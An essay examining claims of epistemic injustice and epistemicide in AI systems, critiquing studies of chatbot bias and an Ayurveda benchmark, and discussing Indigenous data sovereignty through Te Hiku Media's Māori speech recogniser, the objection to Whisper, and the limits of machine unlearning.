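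*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* argues that a model which processes Swahili worse than English in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. But a model can garble what people say without disbelieving them, just as a bad telephone line can. The injustice arises when somebody relies on the garbled version. Suppose an asylum official reads a poor machine translation, finds contradictions that the applicant never uttered, and refuses the claim. The official trusted the software over the applicant, which Kay and colleagues call a "credibility excess". They think testimonial injustice by algorithm always depends on one. The agency that bought the software without testing it deserves some of the blame too.

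Hermeneutical injustice can occur without a culprit because it comes from flaws in a society's shared concepts, so a model could make it worse without anyone intending harm. Kay and colleagues describe pictures from the image generator Midjourney in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors smile at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors. The pictures give a false idea of the conquest, but it is less clear that they leave any living group unable to understand its own experience, as Fricker's definition requires.

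Kay and colleagues cite more troubling evidence about language, from other researchers who asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew. For a strike on alleged Kurdish fighters, it gave lower figures in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the northern Kurdish language. Two different death tolls for the same strike can't both be right, so some people got worse information because of the language they asked in, which is a serious fault whatever it is called.

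The harm depends on who uses a model and how much they trust it, so examining the model alone will miss much of it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sensibly treats resistance to epistemic injustice as something to assess across a whole deployment, including whether the people affected can challenge the system's output.

### Epistemicide and generative erasure

"Epistemicide" is a much graver charge. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022) quotes the Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who defines it as "the destruction of an immense variety of ways of knowing" in colonised societies, as Western standards of valid knowledge displaced them. The word applies only if people in power destroyed or displaced an existing way of knowing. A government that punished children for speaking their own language at school would be a plausible example.

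The word "epistemicide" also implies that people lost something worth having, or at least lost it unfairly. Nobody uses it for the decline of bloodletting, which European doctors practised for centuries and mostly gave up as evidence mounted that it did little good.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, argues that language models could automate the process, and calls the result "generative hermeneutical erasure". The argument runs roughly as follows:

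1. A people relies on certain concepts to explain life, and treats them as settled.
2. Language models explain the same things in Western terms by default, and present these as objective.
3. People turn to the models more and more often.
4. Their own concepts fall out of use, until they can no longer make sense of their experience in those terms.

Mollema's example is the Akan people, most of whom live in Ghana. They explain a person partly through *okra*, which gives life to the body; *sunsum*, an activating principle; *mogya*, the blood that makes people social beings; and *ntoro*, which a father passes to his children. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers used the Akan concepts.

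This supports only the second step. ChatGPT had no indication that an Akan person was asking, and Mollema accepts that it can define the words and shouldn't answer in Akan terms by default. The third and fourth steps are predictions about people. To test them, someone would have to find out whether Ghanaians who use chatbots heavily stop talking about *okra* sooner than similar Ghanaians who don't. Even then, some might have dropped the concept after learning biology and thinking it over, which would be a change of mind rather than erasure.

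Akan thought also contains more than one view to preserve. The Ghanaian philosophers Kwame Gyekye and Kwasi Wiredu disagreed about whether *okra* is an immaterial soul or something closer to a physical thing. A chatbot that gave a single "Akan answer" would take a side or hide the dispute.

Mollema also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to tell reporters who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. That looks like ordinary censorship. It suppresses knowledge more directly than anything in the Akan example and has nothing to do with Western concepts.

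### Twelve names and four questions

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, make the charge of epistemicide against today's chatbots on the basis of their outputs. The two South African academics put near-identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly using the free versions. They chose 12 names to suggest different racial and gender groups, and asked each chatbot to finish two stories about each person. In one, the person gets out of bed. In the other, the person collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, and can't wait to tell the family. They also asked four questions about development, such as how African countries can achieve it. In total they submitted

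$$(12\times 2+4)\times 4=112$$

prompts.

McKenna and Tshuma found that ChatGPT's characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, with little money and a family that had made sacrifices for them. One of them, Mthokozisi Sithole, touches a notebook of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big", while Schalk, an Afrikaner, has a timetable for his first year at university and plans to join the engineering society. ChatGPT gave women feelings and relationships and gave men projects. Given only the name Sioux McKenna, it placed her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When she was logged in, it correctly described her as a researcher in Makhanda who drinks rooibos tea.

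The pattern is believable, but the evidence for it is weak. McKenna and Tshuma quote striking passages without counting how many stories fit the pattern. The quoted passages about Schalk mention thanking his teachers and waiting for a university place, so they appear to come from the certificate story. Those about Mthokozisi and a woman called Nompilo appear to come from the story about getting out of bed. A story about finishing school is more likely to contain plans, whoever the character is. All three clearly Afrikaner names are men's, so comparing Schalk with Nompilo can't separate the effect of race from that of gender. A better test would run each prompt many times and have people who couldn't see the names count the plans. McKenna and Tshuma describe their findings as suggestive rather than definitive.

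In their answers about development, all four chatbots compared countries by standard measures such as national income and literacy, after a short warning that the terms were problematic. None mentioned the Egyptian economist Samir Amin or the theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, which the historian Walter Rodney set out in 1972. Only one of the 16 answers mentioned *Dead Aid*, the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo's attack on foreign aid, and only to note that people disagree about aid. McKenna and Tshuma call the absence of African feminist scholars in particular "a form of epistemicide".

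That goes too far if the word keeps Santos's meaning, since nobody has destroyed these scholars' books, and McKenna and Tshuma accept that chatbots can write about African thinkers when asked. They don't report whether the answers named any Western economists. If the chatbots named almost nobody, Amin's absence means little. The absence of Rodney's argument matters more. A teacher could object on ordinary academic grounds that a student who asks why some countries are poor, and reads only about governance and infrastructure, has seen one side of a long dispute.

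McKenna and Tshuma object that the chatbots' stories define Black characters by family duty, and say this views African life through a Western individualist lens. But if the characters had private ambitions and never thought about their families, a critic could say the chatbots had imposed Western individualism on them. McKenna and Tshuma do not say what a good story would look like, so it is hard to know what result would have counted against their thesis.

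### Erased compared with what?

Other researchers leave the same gap. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine papers on erasure by language software and found that they rarely state what a better output would be. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who alleges erasure should specify six things. Their example is a machine-written summary of a news story, which ends by saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting":

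- The target is whatever the critic thinks the software has erased, here the role of the police.
- The object of analysis is the place where it happened, here the summary.
- The background conditions are the unjust patterns that the output repeats, such as news reports that play down police violence.
- The base knowledge is what the output ought to reflect, here the original story.
- The alternative is an output that repeats the unjust pattern less, such as "police officers shot and killed him".
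- The de-emphasis is the difference between the two, here wording that hides who fired.

Some of the nine papers are vague about the unjust pattern, mentioning only things like "existing power structures". One paper measured "geographic erasure" by how often a model completes "I am from" with each country's name, compared with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why those two numbers should match, when the model could just as well reflect where its users live.

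The six-part definition improves McKenna and Tshuma's case about development. The target would be the theory that colonialism caused underdevelopment, and the base knowledge would be the published literature on the subject. The alternative would be an answer that gave the theory a paragraph beside its rivals, and anyone could then check the 16 answers against it. Mollema's case is harder to complete because somebody still has to say how a chatbot should answer if it shouldn't default to either Western or Akan terms. Liu and colleagues credit Mollema with at least facing this problem.

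The definition has no rule for handling false claims. Under the definition, an alternative is better if it repeats less injustice, and the output must reflect the base knowledge, but people have to decide what counts as knowledge. This is easy when the base is a news story but much harder when two medical traditions disagree about whether a medicine works.

### An answer key for Ayurveda

Ayurvedic medicine has its own colleges, degrees and examinations in India, so its teachings are easy to turn into test questions. *BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) contains 74,166 questions from more than 40 government and professional examinations in Ayurveda, farming, finance and law. About 71% are in English and the rest in Hindi. The largest topics in Ayurveda are general medicine (3,134 questions) and pharmacology (2,972). The answer keys came with the examination papers. Software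 extracted the questions and answers, and experts then checked them.

| Model | Ayurveda | Finance | Farming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.74% | 54.97% | 73.50% | 76.49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.20% | 61.43% | 72.70% | 76.68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.78% | 71.05% | 69.41% | 68.38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.99% | 61.48% | 59.73% | 61.47% |
| Param-1 | 39.97% | 31.42% | 32.18% | 35.17% |

More than 90% of the questions are multiple choice, with at most four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

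$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4}.$$

GPT-4o's score of 59.74% then means that it could answer about 46% of the questions without guessing. It scored 62.75% in English and 54.73% in Hindi. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

Devane and colleagues call Ayurveda the most challenging subject, but GPT-4o did worse in finance. Param-1, a small model designed for Indian languages, did better in Ayurveda than in any other subject. So the results don't show that models are uniformly bad at traditional knowledge, and they suggest that training on Indian material may help.

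Exam questions about Ayurveda can't show whether it works. An examiner might ask which *dosha*, or bodily principle, is associated with heat. The right answer is "pitta", and a doctor who thinks there are no doshas should still give it. The answer key can confirm that Ayurveda teaches that a remedy cures fever, but not that the remedy does cure it.

Many examination questions leave out the words "Ayurveda teaches that" because the students know which examination they are sitting, but a chatbot's users may not know that an answer should be read that way. Suppose the colleges recommend 100 remedies, of which 30 are supported by trials, 60 are untested and 10 are dangerous (these numbers are invented). A model that treated everything in the textbooks as true would get full marks, and so would a model that knew the textbooks equally well but would warn a patient about the 10 dangerous remedies.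 To distinguish between them, a benchmark would have to ask about each remedy twice, once about what Ayurveda teaches and once about what the remedy does to people.

### A poisonous remedy and a reliable forecast

Attributing each claim to its tradition partly solves the problem of contradictions between traditions, because a dataset can truthfully record that one tradition recommends a medicine and another forbids it. But a person about to take the medicine needs more than that. A chatbot could report what a tradition teaches, endorse it, compare it with trial evidence, or decline to discuss it. Two real cases show how much this choice matters.

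Some Ayurvedic medicines deliberately contain processed lead or mercury. Practitioners hold that the processing makes the metals safe, but doctors have treated people for lead poisoning after they took such medicines.

Farmers in the Andes of Peru and Bolivia look at the Pleiades, a star cluster, in late June. If the stars look dim, they expect poor, late rains and put off planting potatoes. In 2000 the anthropologist Benjamin Orlove and two climate scientists explained why this works. In El Niño years there is more thin, high cloud over the mountains in June, which dims the stars, and less rain falls in the following growing season.

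| Policy | Medicine containing lead | Forecast from the Pleiades |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Accurate, but a patient may take it as advice | Accurate, but a farmer can't tell whether to rely on it |
| Endorse | May poison the patient | Useful, because the farmers happen to be right |
| Compare with trial evidence | Warns the patient | Supports the farmers now, but could not have done so before 2000 |
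| Decline | Doesn't recommend the medicine, but gives no warning either | Withholds a good forecast |

Endorsing whatever a medical tradition teaches is dangerous. It would have been dangerous in the West too, where doctors prescribed mercury well into the twentieth century. Declining to answer leaves a patient who already has a remedy without a warning, even if it seems cautious. A developer who made a chatbot decline only questions about non-Western medicine would also be implying that such medicine isn't worth discussing.

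Reporting the teaching alone suits a student preparing for an examination. For a patient or a farmer, it is usually best to report the teaching and then compare it with the evidence, as long as the comparison distinguishes claims that have failed a test from untested ones. In 1999, a careful answer about the Pleiades would have been that farmers had long relied on the method and scientists had yet to check it. "There is no scientific evidence for this" would also have been true, but most people would have taken it to mean that the method didn't work.

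Comparison is not perfectly neutral, because trials cost money and companies have more reason to test a drug they can patent than a plant anyone can pick. A dataset that relied on trials alone would favour whatever somebody had paid to test. Long experience is also evidence, particularly about things farmers see every year. It is weaker evidence about slow poisons, because a patient who falls ill months later may not connect the illness with the medicine. Some teachings, such as those about who may sing a certain song, make no prediction that a trial could test, so a dataset should simply record the teaching and who holds it.

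### Relativism, pluralism and universalism

Comparing two traditions requires a standard that applies to both, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. Universalists think that whether a claim is true, or the evidence for it good, doesn't depend on whose claim it is. Their best argument is that a tradition's beliefs don't change how the world works. Lead, for example, damages the nerves of people who believe it is safe. Universalists can hold this view without thinking that Western science has found all the universal truths, and they can readily admit that the Andean farmers knew something the scientists didn't.

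Relativists think a claim is justified only relative to a system of rules for judging claims. Their best argument starts from the fact that nobody can defend such a system without using it. A scientist who defends trials by pointing to their past success relies on observation, and someone who consults an oracle can ask it whether oracles are reliable. Since neither can defend their system on neutral grounds, the relativist concludes that neither system is correct in itself.

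The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in his 2006 book *Fear of Knowledge* that this conclusion doesn't follow. A person can't prove that her eyes work without using them, but that doesn't make them as unreliable as a coin toss. Relativism also undermines its own defence. If reasons are good only relative to a system, a relativist's reasons needn't persuade anyone who uses a different one. A more modest relativist could say that people simply adopt a system, much as they support a country's laws without thinking they are laws of nature. This position is more consistent, but a relativist who holds it can't say that a developer who adopts a narrow system has made a mistake.

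Boghossian also thought relativism was bad politics for the oppressed. If the powerful can't criticise the beliefs of the people they rule, because each group has its own standards, then those people can't criticise the powerful either without an open double standard.

Pluralists take a position in between. They think there can be several good ways to describe or investigate the same thing, but not that every way is good. A road map and a geological map of the same hills have different lines on them, and both can be accurate, but either could also put a river in the wrong place. The choice between the two sorghum varieties called for this kind of pluralism because it depended on what the crop was for.

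Lockwood's version goes further by recommending that AI systems be given more biases, from more points of view. Her examples don't require anything so radical. In one, diagnostic tools missed liver disease in women at twice the rate they did in men, because the training data contained mostly male cases. That is an injustice only if the women really had liver disease, which is a universalist claim. Lockwood also wants to keep society's bias against human trafficking, so even her pluralism has limits, and she needs some way to decide where they lie.

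Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding developed, holds that people's social position affects what they are able to notice, and that people with little power sometimes see more. A servant has to understand her employer's household as well as her own, while her employer can know almost nothing about hers. The theory is nearly the opposite of relativism, because one person can see more than another only if there is something there to see. The advantage is limited to certain subjects. Flint's residents knew before the officials did that something was wrong with the water, because it came out of their taps, but it took laboratory tests to establish how much lead was in it.

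### Which decolonial claims need relativism

Wiredu shows how far decolonisation can go without relativism. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) quotes his definition of conceptual decolonisation as removing ways of thinking that came through colonisation and remain "owing to inertia rather than to our own reflective choice". One of his methods was to restate a philosophical problem in Akan and see whether it still arose, since a problem that disappears in translation may have come from English rather than from the world. He argued that the theory that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact becomes almost empty in Akan, which uses much the same expression for being true and being a fact.

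Wiredu believed that people of different cultures can understand and correct one another, and people who apply his test may keep a category or reject it. If the growers think about the agricultural college's categories of crops, soils and pests and decide to keep them, then on his account they have decolonised those categories without changing any of them. Táíwò's defence of Africans who adopt modern ideas is similar. A dataset team can't decolonise the categories for the growers, though, because the choice has to be their own.

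Most of the other decolonial claims about data don't depend on relativism either. The claim that training data over-represent a few countries can be checked by counting. The claim that colonial officials dismissed sound knowledge out of prejudice depends on the knowledge being sound, or at least on the officials having had no good reason to doubt it. Claims about who should control a community's records are about rights, which people can have whether or not everything in the records is true. Demands for new categories, or for an answer key that serves the growers' purposes, require only pluralism. Santos himself rejects relativism and wants people to judge different kinds of knowledge by what they can do in a particular situation.

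Other claims can be read both ways. Mollema objects that language models present Western ideas as a "view from nowhere". This is a good objection, and a universalist should agree with it, if it means that the models pass off local assumptions as universal without justification. If it means that no claim could ever hold for everyone, it depends on relativism, and it would apply to the warning about lead as much as to an individualist theory of the person. McKenna and Tshuma's call for plural "knowledges" is ambiguous in the same way.

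Only the boldest claims need relativism, such as the claims that every tradition's medicine is equally valid or that outsiders can never say a tradition has got a fact wrong. A developer who accepted these claims would have to leave the remedy that contains lead in the dataset without a warning. The developer also could not criticise the colonial officials who dismissed local knowledge, since those officials were following their own standards.

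## Who may decide how a community's knowledge is used

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should govern how data about them and their knowledge is collected, owned and used. A healer can be wrong about a remedy and still deserve a say in who copies her notes, films her at work or trains a model on the footage.

### Privacy, copyright and the state

Suppose a linguist records an elder singing a song her family owns. Privacy law protects the elder as an individual. If she agrees to the recording, or nobody could identify her from it, privacy law places few further limits on its use, and her relatives still have no control over their song. *Cultural Case Study*, an online lesson on Māori data sovereignty, lists principles that treat the group as having rights of its own. One is that in some contexts "collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals".

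Copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever made it, in this case the linguist or a university. It expires after a fixed number of years, and nobody can copyright the ordinary words and grammar of a language.

State data sovereignty, as Te Hiku Media explains in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), means managing data according to the laws and customs of the country where they are located. If a family's recording is on a server in Auckland, New Zealand law applies to it. That may prevent an American company from controlling the recording, but it doesn't give the family control, and the New Zealand state spent generations trying to replace the Māori language with English.

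### Principles, consent and labels

Indigenous organisations and their allies have developed several ways to put the claim into practice.

| Instrument | Who has to act | What they have to do | Whether it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Anyone who holds Indigenous data | Ensure collective benefit, respect Indigenous authority to control the data, and act responsibly and ethically | Only if a funder, archive or journal adopts them |
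| OCAP | Researchers who work with First Nations in Canada | Accept First Nations' ownership, control, access and possession | Mostly through research agreements and ethics rules |
| Free, prior and informed consent | Governments, companies or researchers who want something from a people | Ask before starting, without pressure and with the facts, and accept a refusal | Where national law or a contract requires it |
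| Traditional Knowledge labels | The community attaches a label, and users follow it | Depends on the label, such as crediting a people or playing a song only in its season | No, because a label is a notice rather than a licence |

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published CARE in 2019 as a companion to FAIR, the earlier principles for making scientific data easy to find and reuse. A dataset can meet the FAIR principles even if it was collected from people without their agreement. OCAP is more specific than CARE. It includes possession because whoever physically holds the only copy of some data can ignore the people who supposedly own them.

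Labels offer especially little protection against web crawlers. The software that extracts plain text from a page normally discards a notice beside a recording or story, so a developer may never see it.

Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, compared CARE with Australian and Māori principles and found four common themes: respect, long-term relationships, shared control and fairly distributed benefits. Few companies would object to these in general terms, but difficulties arise when a community wants to refuse something a company wants to do.

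### A radio station builds a speech recogniser

For years, Te Hiku Media has had to decide how its community's knowledge is used. It began in 1990 as a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. Its staff recorded broadcasts and important community meetings, and around 2017 they digitised thousands of hours of these recordings. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so they set out to train a computer to do it.

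Speech recognisers usually learn from recordings paired with exact transcripts. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, the staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. The elders provided the kind of speech the staff most wanted to transcribe, but not enough of it. The staff then ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori, and promised to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori people. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, describe the campaign as a story of "community, trust, and sovereignty". A company unknown in Kaitāia might well have struggled to get the same response.

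In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), the team reports that its training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and that its word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The rate is

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

in which $S$ is the number of words the software gets wrong, $D$ the number it leaves out, $I$ the number it adds, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. The team also switched to a newer model design, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the extra speech helped. They measured the rate on their own test set, which means the 10% can't be compared directly with another developer's results.

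The paper describes a model that Te Hiku refused to release even though its error rate had improved. An earlier version tended to lose the text when a second person started talking. The team fixed this partly by joining recordings of different speakers, but the new model sometimes misspelled words with "wh", which earlier models had spelled correctly. Many native speakers in the north pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakarongo* (to listen) for a word that everyone spells *whakarongo*. The new model sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

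An error rate can fall even when a model does this kind of damage. Suppose a new model recovers 30 missing words in a 1,000-word test but splits ten northern words in two. Each split counts as one wrong word and one extra word, making 20 new errors, so the rate still falls by one percentage point. Te Hiku's language specialists decided that no improvement in the rate could justify failing the people the model was for. They were willing to tolerate another new fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical.

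The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had caused the problem, since an "h" sound in English is normally spelled "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variation and over 500 hours of artificial speech that mixed the two languages. The fault went away and the error rate fell again. They made both additions at once, so their diagnosis remains a guess. Still, their decision not to release the faulty model shows what local control can change, because a developer with a hundred languages to support would probably have looked at the lower error rate and released it.

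### A guardian's licence

Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings and doesn't claim to own them. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku manages the data and any tools made from them according to Māori custom, users must respect the people the data came from, and any benefit goes back to those people. Te Hiku does not release the data openly, but considers requests for access.

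*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* describes this as a "living license" that "will evolve as we see fit". That makes sense for a guardian who can't foresee what technology will do, but it would worry a cautious partner, because the terms might change after the partner had built something. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists more definite conditions for recordings in a joint project between Te Hiku and other media organisations. Nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them beyond what was agreed, and the partners will review how well the tools handle dialects.

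A licence mainly restrains people who ask permission first. Someone who copies a recording from a website without asking hasn't agreed to any terms, so the guardian may have to rely on copyright, which somebody else may own.

### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The total included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori and 338 as Hawaiian. (Those figures may be too high. OpenAI's own paper on Whisper acknowledges that most of its supposed Welsh translation data was English that software had mistaken for Welsh.)

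In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Te Hiku's language project that OpenAI probably had no right to much of this speech, that outsiders would gain more from it than Māori would, and that authoritarian governments could adapt such models to monitor Indigenous groups. They were at first excited about adapting Whisper into a bilingual model of their own, and they did not object to the technology itself.

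The complaint about permission applies however well Whisper works and whatever people do with it. OpenAI never explained where the recordings came from, so speakers can't find out whether their voices are among them. In a later online discussion, a user called mahelona wrote that the aim was to learn what the data were and how OpenAI had obtained them, not to get access to them. OpenAI could have answered this modest request with little effort.

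The complaint about profit is harder to assess, because OpenAI gave Whisper away. But companies can build paid services on a free model, and they could compete with Te Hiku for customers who want Māori transcription. Mahelona and colleagues conclude that "only Māori should be selling Māori language as a service". They were writing about technology companies. Taken literally, their conclusion would also stop a non-Māori teacher from charging for lessons, but a teacher with a dozen pupils doesn't threaten a people's control of its language. Te Hiku itself doesn't make ancestry the only test. Its three executives include a Hawaiian, and it says what matters is that the communities guide its work.

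### Sámi text, Algonquian dictionaries and Australian interviews

The Sámi, whose homeland extends across northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and part of Russia, have a longer history of language technology, and much of the argument there is about written text. In 2024 Linda Wiechetek and colleagues at UiT The Arctic University of Norway argued in *The Ethical Question* that developers should not collect whatever Sámi text is online. Developers who can't read the languages don't notice errors or machine-written text, and they often ignore the rights of authors and publishers. The group's own collection separates texts that anyone may use from those with restrictions. The same year, another team at the university gathered Sámi text from the web to train language models, arguing that the languages were being left behind.

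A writer who lets linguists use a novel to improve a spellchecker hasn't necessarily agreed to its use in a chatbot that can imitate it. But if every text needs separate permission, a language with few books may never have enough text for a good model. Wiechetek's colleagues partly avoid the problem by building tools from grammatical rules written by linguists, which requires much less text. Such rules work well for spelling and grammar, but nobody has built a good general chatbot from them.

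Junker (2024), in *Data-mining and Extraction*, raises similar questions after events at a shared infrastructure for dictionaries of Algonquian languages, a family that includes Cree and Innu. An online dictionary is a good test case for what publication permits. Its makers want learners to look up as many words as they like, but may not want a company to copy every entry in an afternoon. Both uses involve the same public web pages but differ in scale and purpose.

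Between October 2022 and June 2023, Cooper and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers on language technology projects in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities to learn how they handle such questions. All 17 emphasised that a project has to start from a community's need and thought that researchers should explain the benefits to both sides at the outset. Some mentioned negotiating rights to the data. Several warned that apps soon stop working and recommended leaving the data in an archive that the community can still open.

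The interviewees' agreement carries limited weight because Cooper and colleagues started with researchers they knew and asked them to suggest others. Most of the 17 were also not Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community. The interviews are good evidence of what careful researchers think they should do, but not of whether communities felt they had any control. The interviewees' advice to begin with what people want also resembles Bird's relational approach, which came out of work in the same country.

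### Staying out and going in

When a community keeps its data to itself, AI models still contain other people's descriptions of it, and these can be bad. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of people from 16 countries doing ordinary things such as cooking, hiking and shopping. They compared these pictures with a basic picture of a person from the same country, using a similarity score on which 1 means a perfect match. The average score was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania. In other words, an American's clothes and surroundings changed with the activity much more than an Egyptian's did.

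The researchers judged pictures of Indigenous people by eye. When they asked for Indigenous Americans in caps, the generator still produced feathered headgear, and when they asked for Indigenous Americans in Parliament, it showed them around a fire. These tests date from early 2025 and newer generators may do better, though a United Nations (2026) article makes much the same complaint about feathers and beadwork.

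Contributing data is also risky, because a community can't easily take its data back or choose who uses the resulting model. Mahelona wrote bitterly in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, slides for a 2022 talk, that if Māori hand over their data, companies will profit and Māori will have "the privilege of being 'saved.'" By late 2026 Māori commentators were still describing the risks of both taking part and staying out. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reports warnings that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that technology leaders say the question is whether Māori will help to shape AI's future.

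Ghosh and colleagues deliberately do not recommend the obvious remedy of collecting more data from Indigenous people, and call such advice "extractivist". They argue that better data would be a superficial fix, and that data collection has itself been a means of harming marginalised people, for example when governments used population records against them.

This is a strong argument against asking people to help, usually unpaid, to repair a product they never wanted. It is also a useful warning to researchers who end papers about bias with a call for more data. But it can't apply to all data collection, or Kōrero Māori would be extractive too. Ghosh and colleagues recommend tools for particular places, built with local training data and local annotators, so their objection must be to who collects the data and for what purpose. They also didn't test whether more pictures would reduce the stereotypes.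 Some of their other suggestions need no new data, such as having the software ask whether a user wants sombreros in a picture of Mexicans.

Data commons are one attempt to avoid the choice between keeping a community's data out of machine learning and contributing them. In a commons, a group pools its data and sets the rules for who may use them. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announced a programme that the research group runs with Microsoft and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The GovLab (2026) reports that Indigenous-led teams in more than 50 countries had submitted 180 applications when the call closed in August. The organisers scheduled a working lunch in New York on 22 September 2026 to bring funders and Indigenous data experts together.

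The large number of applications shows that people want money and help to govern their own data, but not that a commons can keep control once a large company wants its data. Microsoft is an awkward sponsor for protecting that control because it sells AI services. It could make its support more convincing by promising not to train on a commons without permission.

### Who speaks for a divided community?

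A community's right to decide isn't much use until somebody can exercise it. Te Hiku answers to five iwi, but 84% of their members live outside the Far North, and it doesn't speak for Māori elsewhere. Mahelona and colleagues wrote that it is up to Māori to decide whether Apple's assistant Siri should speak Māori, but that leaves open which Māori should decide. Tukaki (2026), in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*, reports that the Māori Language Commission, a public body, worked with Google to improve how its maps pronounce place names. Some people who agree with Te Hiku about Whisper may be delighted with the maps, while others may think the commission should not have helped Google.

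Disagreement within a community is particularly difficult to settle when the knowledge is a language. Suppose 1,000 people speak a language, and 900 of them want a chatbot that speaks it while 100 do not. If the 900 contribute their speech, the chatbot will also learn the language of the other 100. If any one person can veto the project, the 900 get no chatbot. Individual consent can't resolve this because all the speakers share the same grammar, and nobody can contribute only their own part of it.

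A company can also approach one organisation after another until one agrees. Some communities have no recognised body to ask. The sorghum cooperative in western Kenya might have trouble using the claim at all, since UN bodies do not usually count the region's large farming peoples as "Indigenous".

Supporters can reply that every political community is divided, and that France still has authority over its national archives when French people disagree about them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a community's divisions are a reason to let companies decide. But French people can object through elections and courts, and members of an Indigenous body also need some way to object. Different people could also make different decisions. A speaker could withdraw recordings of her own voice, a family could decide how its song is used, and a wider assembly could decide whether to sign a contract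 with Google. This wouldn't satisfy the 100 speakers who were outvoted, but they would have had a say in the decision.

### Knowledge that is already public

Much of what communities want to govern is already in books, newspapers and old archives. A rule forbidding outsiders to repeat published Māori words would be impossible to enforce and bad for the language. A community has a much stronger claim to govern a recording of a song than the vocabulary in it, and the claim is stronger still if someone published the recording against the singer's wishes.

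Defenders of sovereignty can also distinguish permission to read from permission to train a model. A family that let a museum put a song online in 1998 could not have agreed to a model that sings in the same style, because no such model existed. The museum could keep the song online for listeners and refuse bulk copying. This reply is weakened by the fact that it applies to everyone who wrote anything on the web before about 2020. Indigenous peoples can add that outsiders often recorded their knowledge under colonial rule, when refusing was difficult, which gives them a stronger case than most other people whose work is online.

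*Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) describes technologist Amber Craig's work on how Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, could bring back data that others have taken about its land and water, and host them on its own land. Getting a copy back doesn't delete the others, but it lets people correct the record and see it without depending on a distant archive.

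### Can a trained model forget?

mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed retraining Whisper without its Māori speech. Another user replied that only OpenAI could do this, because only OpenAI had the training data. The Māori hours were about 0.2% of the total, but removing them properly would mean training again on the other 99.8%.

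The same user suggested an easier method. Whisper predicts a language label before it transcribes, and a programmer can set the logarithm of the Māori label's probability to $-\infty$, which makes the probability zero, so the model never chooses Māori. But the model's parameters are unchanged, so it retains everything it learned, and anyone with a copy can easily undo the setting. The method would also mainly inconvenience Māori speakers who wanted a transcript.

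Researchers have looked for ways to remove data from a model without retraining all of it. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. If there are ten parts and all the unwanted recordings are in one, the developer has to retrain only one of the ten models. But the developer has to divide the data before training, and this can make the results worse. Other methods adjust a finished model until it seems to have lost the information, but a little further training can sometimes restore it.

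No method for making a model forget its training data helps with the copies of Whisper that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to require consent before training, as the word "prior" in "free, prior and informed consent" implies. A company that has trained without permission shouldn't use this difficulty as an excuse to do nothing, because it can still disclose its sources, pay for what it used and leave the recordings out of its next model.

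### What communities owe to open science

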